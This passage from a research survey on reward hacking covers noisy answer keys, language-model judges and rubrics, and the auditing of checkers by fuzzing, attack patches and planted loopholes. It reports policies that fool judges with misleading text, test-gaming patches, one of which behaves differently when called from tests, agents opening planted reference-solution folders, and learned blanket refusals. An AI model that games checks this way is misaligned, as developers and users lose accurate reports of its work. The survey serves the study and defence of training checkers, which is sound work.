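The model also earned about two and a half times as much reward when trained on wrong keys as when trained on correct ones. The wrong keys matched mistakes it already tended to make, so training reinforced them.

Zhu and Kang found a similar effect with ordinary human mistakes. They took 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and had to correct 372 of them. Across five models, training on the uncorrected examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. A method designed to compensate for noisy rewards didn't reliably help, even in the mathematics experiments, where they gave it the true error rates.

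Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers by pointing out that the papers involve different kinds of noise. When 10% of the checker's verdicts are reversed at random, J is 0.8 on every problem, and the errors cancel out as the problem is repeated. When 10% of the answer keys are wrong, the checker is perfect on nine problems in ten. On the tenth, it always rejects the correct answer and accepts a mistake the model tends to make, so J is negative and more training makes the model worse at that problem.

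The results themselves are closer than the titles. At 10% noise, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points, which is hard to call destructive. At 50%, wrong keys may even be the milder problem. They cost about 3 points on one standard benchmark, because half the problems still teach the right thing, whereas reversing half the rewards leaves J at zero on every problem. (The two papers used different tasks and models, so this comparison is loose.)

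Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Besides the contrast between random and exploitable errors described earlier, they find that persistent errors the policy can't exploit either reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect. They add that random errors can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

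### When a stand-in cannot be hacked

These experiments all concern particular errors. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), the paper on reward gaming discussed earlier, contains a theorem about unhackable stand-ins that covers every stand-in reward. A stand-in is hackable if some change of policy raises it but lowers the intended reward.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also contain an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are slightly different. Under these conditions, a stand-in reward is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies in the same order as the intended reward, unless either reward rates all the policies as equally good.

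Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A stand-in reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

If the stand-in gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the wrong order, so it is safe for a robot that always cleans a fixed set of rooms. If the robot can act at random, it could follow policy A, which always cleans the attic and kitchen, or policy B, which always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time.

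| | Stand-in reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 2 |
| Policy B | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The worse policy now scores higher on the stand-in. If policy B cleaned the bedroom 99% of the time, the stand-in would still count as hackable, but the owner would lose only 0.01 points.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the stand-in, or only policies that are almost never random, because both sets contain open sets. Finite sets of policies remain the exception, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof for them needs one more condition, which rules out sets where the policies' visits to states and actions all lie on a single line. The paper also derives the main theorem from a broader theory that covers errors in an agent's model of its environment. Such errors are harder to avoid, since even a finite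 set of policies doesn't guarantee a useful model that is safe in this sense.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find policy B, or that B would do much harm if it did. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A dishwashing reward that gives no credit for solving climate change is hackable, but that isn't a reason to distrust it.

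The theorem therefore can't help a designer choose between two flawed checkers. By its standard, a checker that rewards "let me verify" is as hackable as one that rewards "reason step by", although one barely harmed the model and the other ruined it. Conditional advantage and starting frequency did distinguish the two, but that result comes from one set of experiments on arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a theory for exploitable errors the largest gap in the field. Such a theory would have to use the checker and the policy's current behaviour to predict which errors will grow.

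## Using a language model as the judge

The rules for clearing the table went wrong because the program needed its own definitions of "broken", "rubbish" and "using". A language model can apply these words without being given definitions. The reward function can prompt one with a written record of the evening and the question of whether the robot cleared the table the way the household would want. If the robot smashed the plates, binned the cutlery or took a guest's dinner away while she was eating, almost any current model will output "no", which the reward function can turn into a 0.

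Designers no longer have to define "clear", because their code can query a language model that already uses the word competently. Researchers call a model in this role a language-model judge. The availability of such judges is the strongest objection to the premise that code has no ready-made access to everyday concepts.

### From a rubric to a reward

Designers can ask a judge for one overall mark, but they often give it a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary language. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions, with a separate rubric for each question. An invented rubric for "I've just burned my hand on a pan, what should I do?" might look like this:

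| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water for about 20 minutes | 5 |
| Says which burns need a doctor | 3 |
| Says to take off any rings before the hand swells | 2 |
| Recommends putting butter or ice on the burn | −4 |

Training then repeats the following steps.

1. The policy writes several responses to the question (16 in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments).
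2. For each response, the program fills in a template with the question, the response and the criteria, and sends it to the judge.
3. The judge returns true or false for each criterion, with a short explanation. The template tells it to return true only if the response meets every part of the criterion.
4. The program adds the weights of the desirable criteria that the response meets and the undesirable ones that it avoids, ignoring minus signs, and divides by the total of all the weights.
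5. The training algorithm compares the rewards within the group and adjusts the policy, as it would with any other checker.

The weights total 14. A response that covers cooling and doctors and doesn't mention butter or ice scores (5 + 3 + 4) / 14 = 0.86. A response that gives all three pieces of good advice but also recommends butter scores (5 + 3 + 2) / 14 = 0.71, so training favours the first.

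Only the third step in computing the reward uses a language model. The rest is an explicit rule with numbers that somebody chose. If the weight for butter were −1 instead of −4, the response that recommends it would score higher, 0.91 to 0.82, even though the judge had marked every criterion correctly.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges give each response an overall mark from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, if a judge assigned 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward was 7.4. Training with judges that compared two responses at a time took about six times as long, because every response had to be compared with every other response in its group.

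### What designers gain

Judges make it possible to train on tasks that have no answer key. HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, with rubrics written by physicians that cover matters such as safety and communication. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on HealthBench with a larger Qwen model as the judge. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 42.8 to 47.4, using a reward that a hand-written program probably could not have provided.

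A prose description of the desired behavior can also give the reasons for it. Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards to Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Anthropic that guided training with one fixed set of principles for all tasks. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, a document it uses to train its Claude models. The previous version listed separate principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. It keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases and sets an order of priority for conflicting aims.

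A judge that is given the reason for a request can use it to decide cases that the requester never thought of. If the household explains that it wants the table clear for a card game, the judge can infer that the half-finished jigsaw has to go, although nobody mentioned jigsaws. Fuller wanted something similar from anyone applying the rule about vehicles in the park. The judge also decides each case when it comes up, which version 3 of the table rule couldn't do.

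The constitution shows that a leading developer considers prose a usable way to state its intentions. It isn't evidence of how accurately a judge would apply them, and developers can use such a document in training without a judge, for example to produce responses for the model to imitate.

### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes objects that a trained judge is still a function that turns an input into a score, so a policy that searches hard enough for high scores will reach inputs on which the judge is wrong. He gives the example of an image classifier, which may recognize dogs in photographs very reliably. A program that searches for the image with the highest dog score still ends up with something close to random static.

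He also imagines a clever person whose pay depends on the score a language model gives her work. He expects that with years of practice she would become very good at tricking the model.

This reply holds even if the judge's concept of "helpful" is accurate, because a judge can correctly score nearly everything people write and still overrate the strange text that training finds by selecting for high scores. One remedy would be to penalize outputs unlike anything in the judge's training data. Byrnes objects that the penalty would also rule out original ideas, which are the main attraction of reinforcement learning, so people would eventually relax it.

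*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) reaches a similar view from current practice. A checker that only compares answers can't distinguish an honest solution from one the model got by hacking into the answer key. Adding a learned judge catches many obvious cheats. But the policy then maximizes the combined output of checker and judge, so catching the rest depends on how well the judge generalizes to behaviour it hasn't seen.

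The reply is about strong optimization, and language model training may not optimize that strongly. Training starts from a model that imitates human text and usually lasts hundreds of steps. The classifier's static does no harm if the policy never produces anything like it. So the argument needs evidence about how many errors judges make on ordinary responses, and about whether training leads policies to the unusual responses that judges get wrong.

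### Rules and judges on the same answers

In mathematics, a rule-based checker and a language model judge can grade the same responses. Cai, Wang and colleagues studied both kinds of checker in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). Gupta and Joshi report the checkers' error rates on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Checker | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted |
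|---|---|---|
| Rule | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | 16.2% | 33.6% |

Suppose 600 of 1,000 responses are correct. The rule passes about 538 responses, all correct, while the judge passes about 637, of which 134 are wrong. Youden's index is 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the judge, so even if the errors were random, the judge would give a much weaker training signal.

The judge does worse on both measures here, but competition problems with short answers suit a rule better than almost any other task. On general science questions, as mentioned, rules recognize fewer than 60% of correct responses. Not all learned checkers lean toward accepting responses. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

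Designers can also combine a rule with a language model judge. Huang and colleagues used a rule to mark every response first, then sent only the responses it rejected to a small judge with 1.5 billion parameters. A policy trained this way averaged 57.3 on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for the rule alone, and training took about a quarter longer. The advantage on general science questions was 3.6 points.

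They then trained the small judge to be more accurate. Among the responses that the rule had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct ones instead of 49%, and it was also right more often when it accepted one. But it did worse as part of a reward. After about 450 steps, the policy's reward rose sharply while its answers got worse according to GPT-4o, which graded them independently. The best version of that policy scored 55.6, hardly better than a policy trained with the rule alone. Some judges, including this one, have accepted empty or meaningless answers.

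The policy didn't exploit the untrained judge during training, but the judge accepted many misleading answers when Huang and colleagues tested it separately. They suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to find these weaknesses. If so, the 2.3-point gain depends on the policy staying weak, which is a problem for a method meant to make policies stronger.

One judge, a model called xVerify, did hold up in both tests. It gives its verdict without writing any reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues think that a misleading response can steer a judge through its written reasoning. xVerify's task was fairly easy, though, since it only had to compare an answer with a key.

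Judging is harder without an answer key or a test. Plesner and colleagues trained two coding policies on language models' verdicts instead of unit tests, then ran the real tests to evaluate the programs. The policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704, and the one with a 30-billion-parameter judge at 0.871. The judge's quality matters, though a high score on a fixed set of responses doesn't guarantee that a judge is good.

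### Weak and strong judges with the same rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics to train copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the judge, which was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. For reference, a panel of three frontier models from different companies marked the same responses against the same criteria but had no influence on training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

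Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met but that all three panel models rejected.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the new credit the weak judge gave was wrong. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score rose for longer and stayed up. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge at about the same rate as the smaller policy.

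The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, which the burn rubric can illustrate:

- The response says to hold the burn under the tap but doesn't say for how long, and the judge counts the criterion as met. Meeting only part of a criterion accounted for 36% of the cases.
- The response says that some burns are serious, and the judge infers that those are the ones that need a doctor. About 35% of cases involved something the response had left unsaid.
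- The response says to watch for swelling, and the judge accepts that as advice about rings. In the remaining 29%, the judge matched the topic or a related idea instead of the actual claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same. A tired human marker would make them too. In these runs, vague, wide-ranging answers were enough to fool the judge, so the policy didn't need to find strange inputs like the static that fools an image classifier.

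These results partly support using a language model as the judge, since a better judge removed most of the errors and the rest didn't grow during training. But the panel also consists of language models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members' pass and fail labels with those of medical and science experts. The members matched the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, scoring around 80 out of 100 on a measure that balances the two kinds of label. So the panel can miss mistakes that all such models share.

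*RubricEval* (2026) tested language models as judges of individual instruction-following criteria, and found that even strong, widely used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 struggled with the hard ones. Judges did better when they marked one criterion at a time instead of a whole list, and when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried marking criteria one at a time, but this changed agreement with their medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

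### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Suppose a judge makes no mistakes. A response that gives all three pieces of good advice about the burn and then tells the reader to burst any blisters still scores 1.0, because the rubric lists butter and ice but not blisters. A better judge can't correct this specification error, since the judge's task is to apply the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this in the run with the strong judge. They showed the panel of three models pairs of medical responses, one from before training and one from after. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78% when it didn't. On scores out of 7, the trained model's responses were 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

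The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including things. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that a response meets by containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a certain format. Less than 9% was on being correct or on leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. Responses to medical questions also became almost three times as long.

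Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could be bad. A rubric writer thinks about good answers and doesn't think of one that recommends bursting blisters. Yudkowsky's rescue wish fails for the same reason.

The instructions may partly explain the size of the reversal. The prompt for the comparison without a rubric required the models to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one, which favours the untrained model. Each configuration also had only one training run, and the link between the rubrics' make-up and the decline is a correlation. But the direction was the same in all four main runs, and using the strong judge reduced the decline in overall quality by roughly half or more.

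This finding also weakens the evidence from medicine. HealthBench's own rubrics put about 76% of their weight on things a response should contain, so a rising score could partly reflect longer answers that mention more. Wang and colleagues' gain from 42.8 to 47.4 may be real progress, but the score alone can't show how much of it a doctor would welcome.

Designers could add criteria such as "contains no false medical claims" or "is no longer than it needs to be". Mahmoud and colleagues suggest trying this, and there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't help. But the judge would then have to determine whether each claim is true instead of looking for a phrase about running water, which would replace some of the specification error with a risk of checker error.

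Language models seem to be better at applying rubrics than at writing them. In *RubricBench* (2026), judges that received rubrics from people did better than judges that wrote their own, and giving models more computation to write rubrics didn't close the gap. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies trained with rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 for policies trained with rubrics based on a reference answer.

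### How long a flaw goes unnoticed

A judge's natural flaws overlap, which makes it hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang and colleagues therefore planted flaws of their own. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the normal rubric score whenever a response had some irrelevant feature, and tracked the normal score separately. They tried four features on HealthBench and the same four on a set of instruction-following tasks, which gave eight runs. On the instruction-following tasks, the results were as follows:

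| Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 |
| A particular layout | 301 |
| Praise for the response itself | 478 |
| Phrases that bless the reader | Never |

On HealthBench, exploitation began between steps 68 and 460 for three of the features. The layout never caught on there.

The delay seems to depend on whether a feature is more common in good responses or bad ones. In the first 60 steps, the odds that a response contained the favoured words were slightly higher among good responses than among bad ones, so training on the real task was enough to make these words more common. For self-praise, the odds among good responses were only about half those among bad ones. Training on the task therefore worked against self-praise, and the policy took four times as long to adopt it. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern with trigger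 phrases in arithmetic, where conditional advantage played the role that these odds play here.

Once a policy learned to exploit a flaw, its performance could drop sharply. With the bonus for self-praise, the model's HealthBench score fell to 36.1, below the 42.8 it had before any training. Some of these policies hardly declined on a general benchmark graded by another language model, possibly because that model rewarded the same features.

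The two runs without exploitation are mild evidence against the claim that policies find every flaw. Wang and colleagues think the features were too rare in those tasks and that the policies might have found them with longer training. A bonus of 0.5 is also large, given that the rubric score can't be higher than 1. Natural biases are probably smaller, and may take longer to exploit or be outweighed by real differences in quality.

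In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which flaw a policy will exploit first by multiplying how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose one trick appears in 0.1% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time, while another appears in 2% and fools it 10% of the time. The products are 0.0009 and 0.002, so the policy should exploit the more common trick first, even though the judge is far more vulnerable to the rarer one.

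They tested this in 36 training runs with seven judges, after teaching the starting models to produce various patterns at different rates. Policies exploited the judge in 12 runs. The first pattern the policies used had the highest product in all 12, but the highest rate of fooling the judge in only 6. Exploitation occurred only on hard questions, where a response that fools the judge stands out from a group of failures. The other 24 runs show that a judge with known flaws can go unexploited for a whole training run, at least one of that length.

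### Judges that reason first

A judge that reasons before giving a score might be harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge. They trained smaller models to reproduce its scores, used those models as judges in reinforcement learning, and then used GPT-OSS-120B to score the resulting policies.

Some of the judges gave their scores immediately, and every policy trained on one of these eventually earned a nearly perfect score from its judge while its score from the reference model fell. Using judges with up to 14 billion parameters only delayed this. Nothing else the researchers tried prevented it, including a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which is a mild form of the remedy Byrnes discusses. Rubrics from the reference model raised one judge's agreement with that model from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the policy exploited that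 judge too.

Policies trained with the judges that reasoned first also scored highly with the reference, so these judges seemed to solve the problem. But when Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that one of the best-scoring policies had stopped doing the tasks properly. It had learned to write text that misled its judge, and the same text misled the reference and GPT-4.1, which scores responses on a popular public benchmark. The researchers rewrote the reference's instructions to warn against the trick, but this didn't work.

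This is the best evidence for Byrnes's reply. The policy had 8 billion parameters and was much weaker than the models it fooled, so being more capable than the policy isn't enough to make a judge safe. The result also casts some doubt on every study that uses one language model to check another's scores, since training against one judge can produce responses that fool both models.

It isn't clear whether reasoning makes a judge better in general. It delayed visible problems in Liu and colleagues' experiments and improved accuracy in *RubricEval*, but the most robust judge in Huang and colleagues' experiments didn't reason. The tasks differed a great deal, and nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of judge across them.

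*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) reports that a single policy trained directly on a language model's rewards learned to exploit the judge in every set-up the researchers tried. They suspect that strong optimization will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless the training process includes something to prevent it. They propose training models to debate, so that one can point out what is wrong with another's answer.

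Using several judges at once is simpler, but it helps only if they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models were worth about two independent votes because their errors overlapped. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that where the judges shared a slight doubt, the trained model learned to refuse as a fixed rule, and a jury of judges didn't prevent this.

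Suppose a judge scores cautious answers 0.52 on average and equally good direct answers 0.48. Nobody reading its verdicts would notice the difference, but cautious answers would beat the group average slightly more often in every round, and over enough rounds they could replace the direct ones.

### What remains of the premise

A program can now call a language model that applies "helpful" to ordinary responses about as consistently as many people would, without anyone having to define the word. The premise that everyday concepts such as "clean" or "helpful" are not available to code ready-made is therefore no longer literally true. For the table-clearing robot, a model judge would probably have caught all the failures of versions 1 to 4.

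However, the program receives one model's score, and training raises that score whether or not it is right. The judge is a far better stand-in for the concept than a hand-written rule, but the third premise, that a stand-in gives the wrong score somewhere, still applies. Its errors are also harder to find in advance, because nobody can tell from a language model's weights which sentences it will overrate, whereas anyone can read the line of code that ignores plates with a recent handprint.

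Designers still have to decide what the judge observes and what to ask it. A robot hand that hovers in front of an object could fool a judge with the same camera view, just as it fooled people. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge applied its rubrics well, but the responses still got worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover.

Most of these experiments fit Byrnes's conclusion that a fixed judge fails if a policy optimizes against it hard enough, although they used small policies and no theorem predicts when failure begins. Many runs ended before the judge failed. A judge that is accurate on the policy's current responses can therefore be a good reward for a while, and how long depends on the policy as much as on the judge.

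## Testing a reward function before and during training

Designers can test a reward function before any policy trains on it by running it on responses whose correct verdict they already know. If the checker uses an answer key, they can make these responses by rewriting the key's answer in an equivalent form or by changing its value slightly. This table lists such responses to the coin question, whose key is 1/2, and shows how two simple checkers would mark each one. Wrong verdicts are in bold.

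| Final answer | Correct verdict | Compares characters | Searches for "1/2" anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.5 | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** |
| 2/4 | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** |
| 1/20 | Fail | Fail | **Pass** |
| −1/2 | Fail | Fail | **Pass** |
| 1/2 or 1/4 | Fail | Fail | **Pass** |

The near misses reveal the searching checker's false positives. If the only wrong answers in the test had been 1/4 and 3, the checker would have produced none.

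Xin's audit of answer checkers, described earlier, used cases like these. Because each rewriting rule applies to every answer in the key, Xin could collect 307,420 verdicts using ordinary processors.

Agents' tasks often have no short answer to rewrite, but designers can damage a piece of work they know is good. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, did this to decide which verdicts of existing benchmarks they could trust. For customer-service tasks, they took an agent's run and removed the last action that changed the database. For bug fixes, they deleted one added line from the human repair. Depending on the benchmark, they then applied some or all of these checks:

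1. The checker accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some candidates and rejects others.
3. If the researchers delete one of its checks, at least one candidate reveals the deletion.
4. A person examines every verdict that contradicts the label the candidate was meant to have.
5. Three repeated runs agree.

The deletion step tests the candidates as well as the checker. If removing a check changes no verdict, no candidate was exercising it. The manual step is necessary because deleting a line may be harmless.

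Reading a checker's mistakes can also reveal problems that counting them misses. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit in which checkers for scientific computing tasks accepted 3 of 800 wrong outputs and rejected 6 of 400 correct ones. In all six rejections, the surface was correct but divided into a different mesh from the reference. The overall error rate is low, but a policy that consistently produced a different mesh could lose its reward every time.

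### Fuzzing

Programmers use fuzzing, the automatic generation of awkward inputs, to trigger faults in software. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applied it to checkers for arithmetic answers, short programs and tool calls. A tool call is a language model's structured request for other software to do something, such as send an email.

The fuzzer starts from a task with a known answer and generates responses in set categories, such as two contradictory answers, a field that appears twice, or a program that prints the expected result instead of returning it. A deliberately buggy checker and a stricter one then mark every response. A response that only the buggy checker accepts is a possible exploit and shows the designer what to fix.

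The buggy checkers accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Since the bugs were planted, these figures don't estimate how often real checkers fail. The more useful result shows how much each repair helped. For tool calls, the checks had these effects as they accumulated:

| Check added | Wrong tool calls accepted |
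|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 87.4% |
| Tool name is right | 74.8% |
| Values are right | 37.4% |
| No extra fields | 24.8% |
| No duplicate fields | 12.4% |
| Nothing outside the message | 0% |

Checking the fields' values removed the most errors, because a checker that only tests whether the required fields are present would reward an email to the wrong person.

The study also measured coverage, the share of responses that a checker can read. An existing validator, jsonschema, failed to parse any of 80 wrong tool calls, so it accepted none of them and appeared to score perfectly. The set contained no correct calls that might have exposed the failure, so a program that always returned 0 would have done equally well.

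### Attacking the tests

Fuzzing with templates finds kinds of mistakes that somebody has already thought of. For coding tasks, auditors also ask language models to look for ways to pass without doing the work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) had three frontier models look for such shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the checkers' code. The models found hacks for 409 tasks (22%), according to a language model judge whose verdicts the researchers partly checked by hand.

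In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested whether tasks were hackable by running code. An attacker saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the human fix, then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the tests on these patches, then gave further inputs to the human fix and to each patch that had passed. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the fix on those inputs.

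With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%) were hackable. One patch checked which function had called it and applied the fix only when called from two of the tests. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the hackable share averaged 57.8% over three runs. It fell to 32.0% when the attacker couldn't see the human fix, a setup closer to what a policy faces in training.

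Some patches counted in these rates may be acceptable alternatives, since different behaviour isn't always wrong. When Sonnet 5.5 could see the fix, the difference appeared on an input described in the bug report for only 21.8% of tasks.

An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6% instead of 22.4% because, on three of the 14 tasks it counted as "hackable", the only passing patches were the human fix or a trivial rewording of it. When the correct fix is short, an attacker looking for an easy way to pass may simply write it.

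Attacking a checker and testing it on damaged outputs reveal different errors. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks and scaled them, added noise or overwrote values. Five checkers accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks when the locations of the optimum were missing. The one-shot attacks had not exploited any of these five checkers.

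### Checking the repairs

Rajan's earlier version also reported that a language model had repaired 9 of 11 hackable tasks for $3.60, a result that Gupta and Joshi repeat in their survey. That count relied on a judge's opinion that the new tests would block the exploits. When Rajan ran the tests, they repaired only 2 of the 8 tasks that were actually hackable.

A repair test has to pass on the human fix and fail on the exploit, and a computer can usually check both by running the test. Across all the runs, the judge was right about only 31 of the 61 tests it endorsed that could be checked this way. Part of the trouble was a bug in the audit's software, which gave the test writer the wrong exploits. But in a run without that bug, the judge counted 7 repairs, and running the tests confirmed only 1.

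The method worked much better with both checks. Rajan's later pipeline produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training set for coding agents, although language models made the final decision that those fixes were wrong.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes an automated loop in which one model attacks a checker, another patches it, and a solver tests whether legitimate solutions still pass. On KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics chips, the loop cut the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to zero. On the more varied tasks of Terminal Bench, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%.

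Careful human repair can leave loopholes too. SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers reviewed its 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026), which took 404 hours of engineers' time, according to Rajan. Sonnet 5.5 then found confirmed hacks for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version, including a query rewriter that was just a table of the 16 tested queries.

Designers with less time can repair the worst test suites first. Gupta and Joshi report that, for the leaky MBPP tests discussed earlier, sampling 16 programs per task was enough to predict where wrong code would earn rewards, and that repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the problem.

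### Watching the gap during training

Tests made before training depend on guesses about what the policy will write. Once training starts, designers can test its actual responses. At regular intervals they score a sample with a slower check that they trust more, such as a larger set of tests, a stronger judge or a person. An invented run with 200 sampled responses each time might look like this:

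| Step | Training reward | Trusted score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The trusted score stops improving after step 200, although the training reward alone suggests steady progress. If every response that passes the trusted check also passes the ordinary one, 36% of rewarded responses are wrong by step 400 (0.32 / 0.90). The designers should then read the responses that pass one check but fail the other.

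At step 200 it would have been hard to tell, because a gap of 0.08 measured on 200 responses has a margin of error of about 0.04 and might be no larger than the gap at step 100. A gap that stays the same size is also less worrying than one that grows, as the leaky MBPP tests showed.

Egashira and colleagues call this pattern a plateau. In a collapse, the trusted score eventually falls. In a delay, it lags behind the score from training with a correct checker but ends up at a similar level.

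Real runs can look worse than the invented example. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a flawed checker's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With exact rewards, the same starting model reached 0.871 on average. Response lengths stayed normal during the hacking, so monitoring length would not have caught it.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes a run in which the training reward rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The true score, measured by executing the model's outputs, rose to 0.617 and then fell to 0.063 as the policy settled on meaningless answers of about 17 tokens. Anyone choosing the final model by its training reward would have discarded the better, earlier version.

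An overall gap doesn't show whether hacking caused the recent gains. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that answer questions about images, therefore also measured the hacking rate among only the responses that the training reward scored higher than the starting model's. Suppose 20 of 100 responses are hacks, and 40, including 16 of the hacks, score higher than the starting model's. The hacking rate is 20% overall but 40% among the higher-scoring responses, so hacks are overrepresented in the apparent improvement.

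The study's main safety experiments left the stronger judge out of the reward, so training never directly rewarded the policy for fooling that judge.

Other benchmarks can also serve as a rough trusted score. At the AI company Poolside, a model's result on SWE-Bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. Adams, Patankar and Martin write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the evaluation team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the jump. The task files turned out to include the software's full version history, which can contain later fixes.

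### Planting loopholes

Designers who don't know what loopholes a task contains can't be sure they have counted every hack. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes adding loopholes whose use a program can detect, and tries this in text-based games. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extends the method to 89 command-line tasks. A script adds an `admin` folder to each task, containing the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left them there by accident. A monitor logs every time the agent reads or changes those files.

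In Roth and colleagues' test, five models opened the files on 23% to 48% of tasks when given no warning. A general request not to exploit vulnerabilities lowered the rate for four of the five. Forbidding the folder by name lowered it to zero for three of them, but designers can only forbid a loophole they know about. According to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are reportedly far less likely to cheat.

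The log reliably shows that an agent opened a file, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The log misses every other way of cheating, so the rates are lower bounds.

Testing one kind of loophole also doesn't measure a model's general tendency to cheat. Roth and colleagues tested four of the models on two other benchmarks. On one, where tests contradicted the instructions, the models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks. On the other, the programming benchmark from *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), they hacked at most 2%. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but hacked the tasks with contradictory tests least often.

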